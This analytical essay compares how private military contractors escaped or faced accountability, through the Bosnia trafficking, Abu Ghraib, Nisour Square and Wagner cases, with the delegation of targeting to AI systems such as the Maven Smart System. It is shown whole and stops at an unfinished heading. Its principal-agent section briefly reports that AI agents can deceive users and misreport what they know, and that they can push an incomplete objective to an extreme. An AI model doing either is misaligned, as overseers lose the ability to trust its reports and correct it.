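# What the record of private military contractors teaches about delegating force to AI systems

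## What does it mean to delegate force to a company or to an AI system?

Private military and security companies (PMSCs) sell armed protection, interrogation, training, weapons maintenance and other military services, often to governments. The United States relied on them more heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan than in earlier wars, and some of their employees killed or abused civilians and prisoners. Prosecutors, victims' lawyers, legislators, diplomats and the industry then spent years trying to hold someone accountable, with uneven results. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for parts of the same work. Some software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and some weapons can select and attack a target on their own. Companies also build and maintain most of this technology. The record of contractors therefore provides extensive evidence of what happens to accountability when a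 state delegates part of its use of force, though people disagree about how far it applies to machines.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines a private military and security company (PMSC) as any private business that provides military or security services, however the business describes itself. These services include providing armed guards for people, convoys and buildings, maintaining and operating weapons systems, detaining prisoners, and training local forces. The definition is based on services because no standard definition separates private military companies from private security companies, as the ICRC's *Questions and answers on the Montreux Document* explains. "Contractor" can mean either the company or a person it employs. Under the ICRC's definition, a firm that operates an AI-guided weapon for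 an army is a PMSC. It is less clear whether a firm that only sells and maintains the software is one.

### Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan

On 31 March 2010, near the peak of contractor employment, contractors for the Defense Department, the State Department and USAID, the US foreign aid agency, employed 262,631 people in Iraq and Afghanistan. The figure comes from *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), the final report of the Commission on Wartime Contracting, a bipartisan panel that Congress set up to examine waste and abuse. These workers outnumbered the American troops and federal civilians there, and more than four in five were Afghans, Iraqis or citizens of third countries. Most were unarmed and did jobs such as moving supplies, putting up buildings, serving meals and cutting soldiers' hair. Between late 2001 and March 2011, the government committed $46.5 billion to logistics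 support and $3.8 billion to guards.

*The Department of Defense's Use of Private Security Contractors* (Schwartz, 2010), a study for Congress's research service, counts the armed minority. On the same day in March 2010, the Defense Department had 11,029 armed contractors in Iraq and 16,398 in Afghanistan. Together they made up about 13 per cent of the department's contractors and a little over 10 per cent of all 262,631 contractors. The true share of that total was somewhat higher, because the count leaves out guards who worked for State and USAID.

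That tenth was sizeable compared with the number of soldiers whose job was to fight. Schwartz estimated that contractors made up 16 to 22 per cent of the department's armed force in Iraq and 26 to 34 per cent in Afghanistan. The ranges are wide because analysts disagree about how many soldiers in a deployed army count as fighters. The data were also poor. The Defense Department did not start collecting figures on security contractors until the second half of 2007, more than four years after the invasion of Iraq, and its officials acknowledged shortcomings in the counts that followed.

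Armed contractors guarded bases, reconstruction sites, convoys and senior officials. Unarmed contractors analysed intelligence, ran operations centres and trained local forces, and some contractors interrogated detainees. Contracts and Pentagon regulations barred the armed guards from offensive operations, and the department maintained that their work was not combat. Many analysts disagreed, partly because they argued that international law does not distinguish between attack and defence in defining participation in combat.

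Governments hired private guards because a company can recruit them faster than an army can train soldiers, the government can dismiss them when the need passes, and each guard frees a soldier for other work. Local recruits also know the language and the terrain. But hiring guards also meant letting them judge when to use force. A convoy guard may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a threat, and the guards from the company Blackwater who shot civilians dead at Nisour Square in Baghdad in 2007 had that power. Supervision did not keep pace, as the number of contract specialists across the US government rose by only 3 per cent between 1992 and 2009. The Commission on Wartime Contracting concluded that reliance on contractors had overwhelmed the government's ability to oversee them.

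A contractor can also steer an attack without operating a weapon. According to Dickinson's *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, a 24-hour patrol by an armed American Predator or Reaper drone could take up to 350 people, many of them contractors. These contractors maintain the aircraft, help with take-off and landing, and study the video. The US Air Force says that contractors do not fly the aircraft during the targeting part of a mission or make targeting decisions. Yet Dickinson cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report of a contractor who, while reviewing live footage, in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target. The military kept formal authority but relied on a company employee's judgement.

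### What software can take over

Military AI raises the same problem of who really decides. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. This wording is close to the Pentagon's 2012 definition. It covers weapons that nobody supervises, as well as weapons that an operator watches and can stop, because these will still fire if the operator does nothing. The campaign group Human Rights Watch distinguishes between weapons with a human "in the loop", who must give the command, weapons with a human "on the loop", who can override, and weapons with the human "out of the loop".

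Supervised weapons have been widely used for years. The US Navy's Phalanx system automatically detects and shoots at missiles that come too close to a ship. When Dickinson wrote, more than thirty countries used defensive systems of this kind, typically in fixed positions and simple surroundings, and against incoming munitions rather than people. The operator often has little time to accept or cancel the machine's choice. The Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 circle over an area for long periods and attack when they detect a target that fits preset conditions. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako places them on the blurred line between supervised and full autonomy. Mako also counts drifting sea mines as autonomous weapons, which makes the category far older than AI, though mines respond to pressure or magnetism while the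 newer systems have to recognise what they are looking at.

How much a state delegates to a decision-support system depends on what the person approving its recommendations can see, how long they have to decide, and whether they are in a position to refuse. The need for approval makes decision support appear to be the mildest form of delegation, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, argues that software can shape lethal force without firing anything, by determining what looks urgent, which places rank highest on a list, and which facts never appear. If the operator has seconds and sees only the final recommendation, a decision-support system comes close to being an autonomous weapon, even though a person still signs off.

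### The Maven Smart System

The leading working example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars, sensors and intelligence reports, and uses AI to pick out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Palantir developed it for Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion. This account comes from *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today.

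In a letter of 9 March 2026 that Reuters and Bloomberg both saw, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, directed that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. That status gives a system stable, long-term funding and makes it easier for all the services to adopt. Every US combatant command was already using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Some accounts treat the designation as complete in March, but on 22 September *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described it as an instruction with a deadline.

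Maven clearly played a large part in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, but its part is hard to measure. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the platform's help, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for *Newsweek*. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Reuters story, published three weeks into the war, also described thousands of strikes and called Maven the military's primary AI operating system. None of these accounts gives the number of targets the software itself proposed, and "helping to strike" could mean nominating a building or only showing it on a map.

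The number of Maven users should be read with the same care. A Pentagon official told Harper's conference audience that it had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Many of those users may have nothing to do with targeting, because Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

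Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, which would make Maven a decision-support system. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". If he is right, human approval is a weaker check than Palantir suggests. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, so outsiders cannot tell what part Maven's output played. The early evidence is discouraging for supporters of military AI, who expect better data to make attacks more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that the first American uses of the technology in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

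Palantir is not the only company involved in Maven. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reports that Maven has also used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, and that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. Wartime contracting had the same layered structure, with much of the work passing through several tiers of subcontractors.

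### The law and the six routes to accountability

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and binds the people and states that carry out an attack, whatever tools they use. The duty of distinction allows them to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying targets, choosing less harmful means where feasible and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

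The states that wrote these rules had human decision-makers in mind. Mako argues that proportionality is especially ill-suited to software, because it requires weighing lives against military gain in a particular setting, while an AI system works from preset measures. The United States holds that existing law is enough if states design and review new weapons with that law in mind. There is no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and a UN conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a mandate for one because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

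When an attack breaks the law, there are six main routes by which somebody might have to answer for it.

1. Criminal trials. A prosecutor charges a person with murder, a war crime or another offence, and has to prove both the act and a guilty state of mind. Command responsibility extends this to superiors who knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.
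2. Civil suits. Victims or their families sue for damages, usually from a company or a government. They need a court that will hear the case and evidence that may be classified.
3. State responsibility. Under international law a state must answer for wrongful conduct that the law attributes to it, which can include the conduct of people outside its armed forces.
4. Contract terms. The government writes limits into the contract, then inspects the work, withholds payment or ends the deal.
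5. Codes and certification. Companies promise to meet a published standard and an outside body checks them. For PMSCs the starting point is the Montreux Document of 2008, which restates what international law already requires of states and adds good practices without creating new obligations, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* sets out. The International Code of Conduct followed in 2010, and its association certifies and monitors security companies and hears complaints.
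6. Administrative and legislative oversight. This covers inquiries, discipline and reform inside a military or ministry, as well as hearings and new laws. In its defence legislation for 2008, for instance, Congress told the Pentagon to write rules that would require a report whenever a security contractor fired a weapon.

If all six fail, the result is an accountability gap, in which unlawful harm has occurred and nobody can in practice make any person, company or state answer for it. Dickinson argues that contractors and autonomous weapons together make this more likely because they split the decision to use force among so many parties.

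Each route works only under certain conditions. A trial needs a defendant within the court's reach, and a contract clause does little unless an official checks whether the company obeys it. For each route, we need to know what made it work with contractors and whether the same condition holds for AI. Some conditions may hold, since a company with money and a government contract supplies Maven, just as one employed the guards at Nisour Square. Others look doubtful. The threat of prison can restrain a guard but not a targeting model, and a prosecutor would have to find a person whose own choices amounted to a crime.

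## What did armed contractors do, and why were so few punished?

Courts convicted only a handful of the contractors who killed or abused people in Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan, and a president pardoned the four best known. In some cases, no court had jurisdiction over the accused. In others, a court had jurisdiction, but investigators had spoiled the evidence or could not reach it. Some governments also did not want a conviction. Several cases had more than one of these problems, but the differences matter because a new statute cannot restore lost evidence, and good evidence achieves little if the only government able to prosecute has decided not to.

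### DynCorp in Bosnia

DynCorp, a US company, provided logistics for American bases in Bosnia after the war ended in 1995. By 1998 traffickers were running brothels across the country with women and girls from the former Soviet Union, whom they sold from one owner to the next. Ben Johnston, a DynCorp employee, named eight colleagues who he said had admitted buying women or girls in 1999 and 2000. The company sent five men home in 1999, but Johnston said the purchases continued.

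In June 2000, one man confessed to US Army investigators in a sworn statement that he had paid a brothel owner 1,600 marks, about $740, for a Moldovan woman and an Uzi sub-machine gun. He claimed that he was rescuing her. UN police found her some weeks later, and she said her price was 3,000 marks. According to *SFOR Contractor Involvement*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2002 report on trafficking, nothing in the Army's file shows that its investigators interviewed her. They concluded that he had committed weapons and procuring offences, but that no federal statute allowed a charge against him and the Army had no further interest. They then referred the matter to the police in the nearby town of Zivinice.

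The police chief there believed that the Dayton Agreement, which ended the war, gave him no power over contractors. "They are above the law," he told Human Rights Watch. He was probably wrong. *Legal Immunity and Impunity for International Community Members Involved in Trafficking*, another chapter of the report, explains that under Dayton only their own countries could try NATO soldiers, but that civilians had immunity only for official acts. Buying a woman was not an official act, but in practice the Bosnian government treated contractors as exempt from arrest. A month after the Army passed on the file, a congressional report indicated that only the United States could try American contractors in Bosnia. By then the man had gone home. DynCorp denied moving anyone to avoid prosecution and said it had dismissed employees for improper conduct. None of those accused faced trial in either country.

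American courts had no clear power over him either. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1957 and 1960 that the military could not court-martial civilians who accompanied it abroad in peacetime, and most federal criminal law applies only inside the United States. Congress started to fill the gap in November 2000 with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA). It lets federal courts try people for what they did abroad while employed by or accompanying the armed forces, if the same conduct would have carried more than a year in prison at home.

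Martina Vandenberg, the lawyer who wrote the Human Rights Watch report, told Congress in September 2004 that MEJA had been available but nobody had used it against a Defense Department contractor. She called this "a failure of political will". That is too harsh for the purchases of 1999 and early 2000, because they came before MEJA and the US Constitution forbids Congress to criminalize conduct after the fact. It is fairer for what came later. The Pentagon took almost four years to produce the regulations MEJA required, although it maintained all along that prosecutors could proceed without them.

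Vandenberg also blamed poor detective work. The Army's investigators had treated buying the gun as more serious than buying the woman, which they described as buying her "freedom". Without her testimony, nobody could test the man's story that he had rescued her.

DynCorp also employed the American police officers who served with the UN mission in Bosnia under a State Department contract, and MEJA did not cover them. One officer admitted that he had "bought out the contract" of a 19-year-old Russian woman and then lived with her for six months. He lost his job but faced no charge. Two whistleblowers had more success in court than any victim. DynCorp had dismissed Johnston for bringing "discredit to the Company", and settled his lawsuit in August 2002. The same month, Kathryn Bolkovac, a police monitor, won her claim against DynCorp for unfair dismissal. She received $153,000, according to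 *Sex Trafficking Scandal in Post-Conflict Bosnia*, a case study by ICoCA, the association that oversees the industry's code of conduct.

### Interrogators and interpreters at Abu Ghraib

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army ran a prison at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, with interrogators from the company CACI and interpreters from another company, Titan. In April 2004 news organisations published photographs of guards humiliating and sexually abusing naked, hooded prisoners. Military investigators concluded that CACI employees had conspired with soldiers to "soften up" detainees for questioning, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026), a statement by lawyers for three former prisoners. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, and the longest sentence was ten years. Prosecutors charged no contractors, and former prisoners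 sued for damages instead.

CACI's interrogators were working under a contract that the Army had placed through the Department of the Interior. This appeared to put them outside the original MEJA, which covered only contractors of the Defense Department. In 2004, Congress extended the Act to contractors of any other federal agency, to the extent that their employment "relates to supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas". The amendment did not cover the abuse that had already happened at Abu Ghraib.

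The lack of a court only partly explains why so few contractors were punished. The original Act covered Titan's interpreters, who worked under an Army contract, unless they were Iraqi. Federal laws against torture and war crimes also apply to American citizens abroad, whichever department is paying them. The Justice Department brought no case against an Abu Ghraib contractor under any of these laws. Prosecutors may have doubted that they could prove who did what inside a closed military prison, although courts-martial convicted soldiers for abuse there, which suggests that at least some of the evidence was good enough.

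### Immunity from Iraqi courts

The occupation authorities had largely barred Iraqi courts from hearing cases against foreign contractors. On 27 June 2004, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government, the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) issued a revised Order 17. The order made foreign contractors immune from arrest, detention and Iraqi court proceedings over acts "performed by them pursuant to the terms and conditions of a Contract". It did not give Iraqi employees this immunity.

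The immunity covered only acts performed under the contract, so it did not protect a guard who robbed a shop on a day off. The case of a guard who shot a driver from a convoy was harder. The contract permitted defensive fire, but one could argue that an unjustified killing fell outside it. Another clause of the order made that argument almost useless, because if the state that had hired the contractor certified that he had acted under the contract, an Iraqi court had to treat that as conclusive. The state could also waive the immunity, expressly and in writing, but it did not have to.

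Order 17 left the home state free to prosecute its own contractors. This arrangement works if the home state has a law that covers them and is willing to use it. It was unclear whether US law covered contractors working for the State Department. Contractors' immunity in Iraq ended on 1 January 2009, when an agreement between the United States and Iraq gave Iraq the primary right to try US contractors. By then the guards from Nisour Square were facing charges in Washington.

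### The shooting at Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded near a site in Baghdad where Blackwater was guarding an American diplomat for the State Department. Raven 23, a Blackwater support team of 19 men in four armoured vehicles, set out to help. Its leader disregarded an order and took the team to Nisour Square, a busy roundabout, where the men stopped traffic.

Two or three minutes later, one of the guards shot the driver of a white Kia in the forehead. The driver, Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al Rubia'y, was 21 and hoped to become a doctor. He was driving his mother, a doctor, to an appointment. Two Iraqi policemen went to the car and waved at the convoy to stop shooting. When the vehicle in front moved away, the Kia rolled forward. The guards fired heavily into it and hit it with grenades, and his mother died too. They kept shooting at people who were taking cover or trying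 to escape. Later, one guard got out of his vehicle and shot a man who had his hands up. Seven of the 19 guards fired. The accused said that insurgents had attacked them, and someone reported incoming fire over the radio, but other team members could not find its source.

Accounts of the massacre give either 17 or 14 dead. The higher figure comes from the Iraqi government's inquiry, which found that nobody had fired on the convoy and recommended a trial, the Associated Press reported. FBI investigators also worked from 17 deaths. They judged 14 of the killings unjustified and thought three might have been justified, including those of the doctor and her son, according to JURIST's *FBI investigators say Blackwater Iraqi civilian killings unjustified* (2007), which relayed a *New York Times* story. The lower figure is the number of deaths in the American criminal case, so three of the deaths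 that Iraq counted never came before a jury. The names in *Four Former Blackwater Employees Found Guilty Of Charges*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Washington, include both the doctor and her son, so the 14 deaths in that case are not the same 14 that the FBI investigators judged unjustified.

### How the case nearly collapsed

State Department agents interviewed all 19 guards within hours. Two days later the guards gave sworn written accounts on a standard form. The form carried a warning that they could lose their jobs if they refused, and a promise that nobody would use their statements, or any evidence derived from those statements, against them in a criminal case. The department followed this routine after every shooting, and all the men whom prosecutors later charged had filled in the form before.

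The routine gave the department quick information about its guards' use of force but made prosecution very hard. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and the Supreme Court treats a statement made under threat of dismissal as compelled. A prosecutor who charges somebody after such a statement must show that all the evidence came from sources independent of it. That was especially difficult here because someone leaked the guards' accounts to the press. ABC News quoted from them within two weeks and later put one online in full. The most important prosecution witnesses, who were other members of Raven 23, had read the leaked accounts.

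A grand jury indicted five guards in December 2008, and a sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty to manslaughter. Judge Ricardo Urbina of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the indictment in *United States v. Slough* on 31 December 2009, after a three-week hearing with 25 witnesses. He found that prosecutors and investigators had "aggressively sought out" the compelled statements and used them to decide whom to charge, although senior colleagues assigned to advise them had repeatedly warned that this put the case at risk. He called many of their explanations for doing so unbelievable.

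In April 2011, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit revived the case in *United States v. Slough*, holding that Urbina had discarded too much evidence. He had excluded the whole testimony of witnesses when only parts of it could have come from the compelled statements. He had overlooked that Blackwater's representatives were telling reporters the same story of an insurgent attack, so a witness who responded to that story had not necessarily drawn on the compelled statements. He had also treated one defendant's statement as contaminating the case against the others. The ruling required a line-by-line review of the evidence but did not excuse the prosecutors.

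The Justice Department brought in new prosecutors and a new grand jury. Prosecutors had dropped the original charges against Nicholas Slatten, a sniper they believed had fired first, after conceding that his compelled statement had tainted the evidence against him. When they charged him again, the appeals court ruled that they had missed the deadline, which is five years for most federal crimes. Murder has no deadline, so they charged him with first-degree murder, a more serious charge that he faced partly because the government had mishandled the earlier one.

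### Convictions, appeals and pardons

The trial began in June 2014. Thirty of the 71 prosecution witnesses came from Iraq, at that point the largest group to travel from abroad to testify in an American criminal trial, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. In October, on its 28th day of deliberation, the jury found Slatten guilty of murder. It convicted Paul Slough of 13 counts of voluntary manslaughter, Evan Liberty of eight and Dustin Heard of six. It also convicted all three of attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence. Slatten was sentenced to life in prison, and the others to 30 years and a day each.

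On appeal, the defendants argued that no American court could try them. MEJA covered State Department contractors only if their employment related to supporting the Pentagon's mission, and these men had been guarding diplomats. They had made the same argument at sentencing, Sam Hananel of the Associated Press reported. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in *United States v. Slatten* (2017), because the judges read "relates to" broadly and considered the men's employment as a whole rather than what they were doing in the square.

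The evidence for that link was quite specific to Iraq. By 2007 the Pentagon's mission there included rebuilding the country, and the diplomats were working on the same project. Blackwater staff had sometimes helped army units in firefights, and they had taken over escort duty from army platoons, which could then return to training Iraqi forces. A guard outside an embassy in a country with no American military operation would have a much better chance of escaping the Act. Prosecutors also have to prove the link to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, so every such case begins with an argument about what the Pentagon's mission was. The Supreme Court could have settled the question but declined to hear the guards' petition in May 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Slough v. United States*, 2018).

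The guards won on other points. The appeals court overturned Slatten's conviction because the trial judge should have tried him separately. Soon after the shooting, a co-defendant had said that he, not Slatten, fired first, and Slatten's jury should have heard that statement. The court also held that the mandatory 30-year term was cruel and unusual punishment in this case. Slatten's retrial in 2018 ended with a hung jury, but a third jury convicted him later that year. In August 2019 he again received life, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, announced in *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007*. The following month Judge Royce Lamberth resentenced Slough to 15 years, Liberty to 14, and Heard to 12 years and seven months. In *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019), the same office quotes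 Lamberth as rejecting any doubt about the three men's guilt.

On 22 December 2020 President Donald Trump pardoned all four, freeing the only people serving sentences for the shooting. The White House cited support for the men from the public and members of Congress, and said that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. UN experts on mercenaries called the pardons an affront to justice. The pardons did not erase the detailed public record of the shooting that investigators, prosecutors and Iraqi witnesses had produced over thirteen years.

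Part of the US government wanted these convictions and pursued them through three trials. But another part had promised not to use the guards' accounts against them, and a president later cancelled the punishment. Prosecuting a government's own contractors takes support from several offices over many years, and any one of those offices can undo the case.

### The bills that failed

Within weeks of the shooting, the House passed a bill to fix the weakness in MEJA. It would have covered contractors of any federal department who worked in or near an area where American forces were conducting a contingency operation, a legal category that includes most modern wars. George W. Bush's administration objected that the bill was vague, applied too many criminal laws abroad, interfered with the FBI and burdened the Pentagon. The Senate did not act on it.

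Later versions addressed some of these complaints. The Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act would have covered civilian agencies' employees and contractors without requiring a link to a military mission. It listed the offences prosecutors could charge and made the Attorney General responsible for investigations. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June 2011, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act* (2013). Senator Patrick Leahy, the bill's sponsor, tried again in July 2014, three months before the Nisour Square verdicts. EBSCO's *Nisoor Square shooting (Baghdad)* reports that this attempt did not reach a full Senate vote either.

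Intelligence work was one obstacle, because administrations of both parties wanted an exception for authorised intelligence activities abroad. The 2011 bills included that exception. Some of the contractors with the greatest opportunity to abuse prisoners worked for intelligence agencies, so the law might have missed some of the worst cases, depending on how courts interpreted "authorised".

### Military courts and the case of Alaa Ali

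Congress had meanwhile created another way to prosecute contractors. American military law had long allowed courts-martial of civilians "serving with or accompanying an armed force in the field" in time of war. In 1970 the highest military court ruled that this meant a war formally declared by Congress, which had declared none since the Second World War. In 2006 lawmakers added the words "or contingency operation". They left almost no record of their reasons, but the change made many contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan subject to military justice for the first time.

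The first contractor to face a court-martial under the new wording was Alaa Mohammad Ali, a citizen of both Iraq and Canada. He was an interpreter for L3, which had bought Titan, and worked with a squad of American military police in the Iraqi town of Hit. In February 2008 another interpreter struck him on the head. Ali took a knife from the squad leader's belt, and in a later confrontation the other man received four cuts to the chest. Lawfare's *Military Jurisdiction Over Civilians* explains that MEJA did not cover Ali because it excludes citizens of the country where the offence takes place. The military dropped the assault charge, and Ali pleaded guilty to taking the knife, making a false statement and obstructing the investigation. He spent 115 days in confinement.

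In *United States v. Ali* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the conviction, but on narrow grounds. The majority reasoned that Ali, a foreigner with no substantial connection to the United States, had no constitutional right to a grand jury or a civilian jury. A critical analysis on Lawfare pointed out that the government had not argued for so sweeping a rule. The decision leaves open whether a court-martial could try an American contractor, who does have those rights. It is also doubtful whether a State Department guard accompanies an armed force. The reform gave commanders a way to discipline civilians who lived and worked with soldiers, but offered little help with a case like Nisour Square.

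### Prosecutions that succeeded

The clearest successful prosecution was that of David Passaro, a CIA contractor who questioned Abdul Wali, an Afghan prisoner, at an American base in June 2003. Passaro kicked Wali and beat him with a heavy flashlight, and Wali died two days after the questioning began. Prosecutors did not charge Passaro with causing the death. In 2006 a federal jury in North Carolina convicted him of assault, and he was sentenced to eight years and four months in prison. He was the first American civilian convicted of abusing a detainee in the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks.

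MEJA did not cover CIA contractors in 2003, so prosecutors relied on the Patriot Act of 2001, which had extended parts of federal criminal law to offences by Americans on US facilities overseas. They had jurisdiction because Passaro beat Wali on a US base. American soldiers there had also seen what happened and could testify. If the beating had taken place in a village outside the base, prosecutors would probably have had neither jurisdiction nor those witnesses.

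In 2011 another jury convicted Justin Cannon and Christopher Drotleff, who worked for a Blackwater subsidiary, of involuntary manslaughter after they fired on a car in Kabul in 2009. They were training Afghan soldiers under a Defense Department contract, so MEJA plainly covered them. Their sentences were 30 and 37 months, and no president intervened.

These cases weaken the claim that contractors operated altogether outside the law. They also show that a conviction needed a statute that clearly covered the accused, witnesses the court could hear, and a government willing to accept the embarrassment. Ali's case had the same advantages, since soldiers supervised him and had no reason to protect him. But the harm he did was trivial compared with the abuse at Abu Ghraib, so the number of successful prosecutions is a poor measure of how well the law dealt with the worst acts.

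### Wagner and the uses of deniability

The United States openly hired DynCorp, CACI and Blackwater, while Russia for years denied any connection with the Wagner Group, Yevgeny Prigozhin's company, which fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several other African countries. Russian law did not recognise private military companies and made mercenary service a crime. *Contractors or Robots* (Calcara, 2022) describes "plausible deniability" as one reason for a state to use such companies, and cites research on how Russia used them in Ukraine to avoid the political consequences of breaking international law. Wagner's lack of formal status, which would normally count as a regulatory failure, was part of its value to Moscow.

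Wagner's men arrived in the Central African Republic in 2018, officially as instructors for the army. At the end of 2020 they helped stop a rebel advance on the capital, and UN experts afterwards reported killings, torture and arbitrary detention by Russian personnel. In 2021 a Central African government commission acknowledged that Russian instructors had committed some abuses, but no public trial followed.

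The company moved into Mali in December 2021, and the military government there also described its men as Russian instructors. Malian soldiers and foreign fighters occupied the village of Moura from 27 to 31 March 2022. In May 2023 the UN human rights office concluded that they had killed at least 500 people, most by summary execution, and had raped or otherwise sexually abused at least 58 women and girls. Its report referred to "foreign military personnel" without naming Wagner, but witnesses described white men who spoke an unfamiliar language, and Western governments identified them as Wagner's. Mali had refused to let the UN investigators visit the village. It maintained that its forces had killed only armed fighters, and within weeks of the report it told the UN peacekeeping mission to leave.

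Jurisdiction was the smallest obstacle to prosecuting Wagner fighters over Moura. Mali could have tried crimes committed on its own soil. It had also joined the International Criminal Court, which can try foreigners for war crimes on a member's territory, but in the three years after Moura the court announced no charges against a Wagner fighter. The larger obstacles were that investigators could not visit the scene, Wagner did not officially exist, and neither Russia nor Mali wanted to identify the men.

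Better evidence might not have changed Russia's attitude. In 2017, men who appeared to belong to Wagner filmed themselves in Syria beating a Syrian man to death with a sledgehammer and mutilating his body. Journalists identified one of them, and in 2021 the victim's brother filed a criminal complaint in Moscow with the help of human rights lawyers. The authorities opened no case. By contrast, on the evening of the Nisour Square shooting, the State Department knew its contractor's name, the names of all 19 guards and roughly what each said he had done. The department then compromised that information as evidence, but it had the information because the government acknowledged hiring them.

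Russia stopped denying its ties to Wagner after Prigozhin's short-lived mutiny in June 2023, when President Vladimir Putin said that the state had fully financed the group, at a cost of 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in a single year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash that August. The Defence Ministry built its own force, Africa Corps, partly from Wagner's men, and it replaced Wagner in Mali in June 2025. Wagner was still in the Central African Republic that summer, while Moscow pressed the government to accept Africa Corps instead. Africa Corps openly belongs to the ministry, so its acts are easier to attribute to Russia. But its members are not much more likely to be tried, because the ministry also controls the names, orders and records that a prosecutor would need.

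## How far does an AI system resemble a hired contractor?

Every attempt to hold the contractors in these cases to account depended on their being people. Prosecutors could charge them, employers could dismiss them and colleagues could testify against them. Before applying their record to software, we need to know how much of the relationship between a government and its contractors still applies when a machine does the work. The best case for the comparison comes from a general theory of delegation that economists and lawyers developed long before AI weapons existed.

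### Principals and agents

In principal-agent theory, the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. The principal gains time and expertise, but the agent usually knows more about the work and may want something different. Economists call the resulting losses, together with the expense of supervising the agent, agency costs. Baker's *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory* applies the theory to private military companies, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. Kolt's examples are commercial, but a government that delegates force goes through the same steps.

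A government that delegates force first has to select an agent. A security company knows more about its recruits than the government does, and it has an interest in making them sound good. The buyer of an AI system also has limited information about what the system can do, especially in a setting where nobody has used it before. The supplier holds the training data and most of the test results.

The government then gives instructions, which can never cover everything. A convoy guard ordered to fire only at threats still has to decide what a threat is. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which products or sales methods are acceptable. Under American law, a human agent is supposed to infer what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask, but software may do neither. Kolt quotes the computer scientist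 Stuart Russell's warning that designers often leave something they care about out of the objective, and that the system then pushes the missing thing to an extreme. A targeting system scored on finding military vehicles, with no penalty for harming the families living nearby, would have this defect. A contract that pays a company to keep diplomats alive, with no penalty for shooting other drivers, has much the same defect.

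Once the work starts, the principal has to find out what the agent is doing. After Nisour Square, the State Department's first detailed account came from the guards themselves. Human agents must by law tell the principal important facts, including their own breaches. Kolt would like something similar for AI, but notes that researchers still cannot reliably tell what a system "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. AI agents can also deceive their users.

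Finally, the principal can reward or punish the agent. Kolt doubts this remedy most, because pay and penalties may have no effect on a system that works at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

The aims also diverge for different reasons. Self-interest causes most of the trouble with human agents, while Kolt finds the evidence of self-interest in AI systems limited, though growing. An AI system can still serve somebody other than its user, since most advanced systems come from companies that have to make money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law, says that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Legal scholars once thought software was exactly such an automaton, but Kolt argues that this description is out of date. If so, a government that uses AI needs to worry about selection, instructions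 and monitoring for much the same reasons as one that hires guards, though it is less clear that the same remedies will work.

### Surrogate warfare

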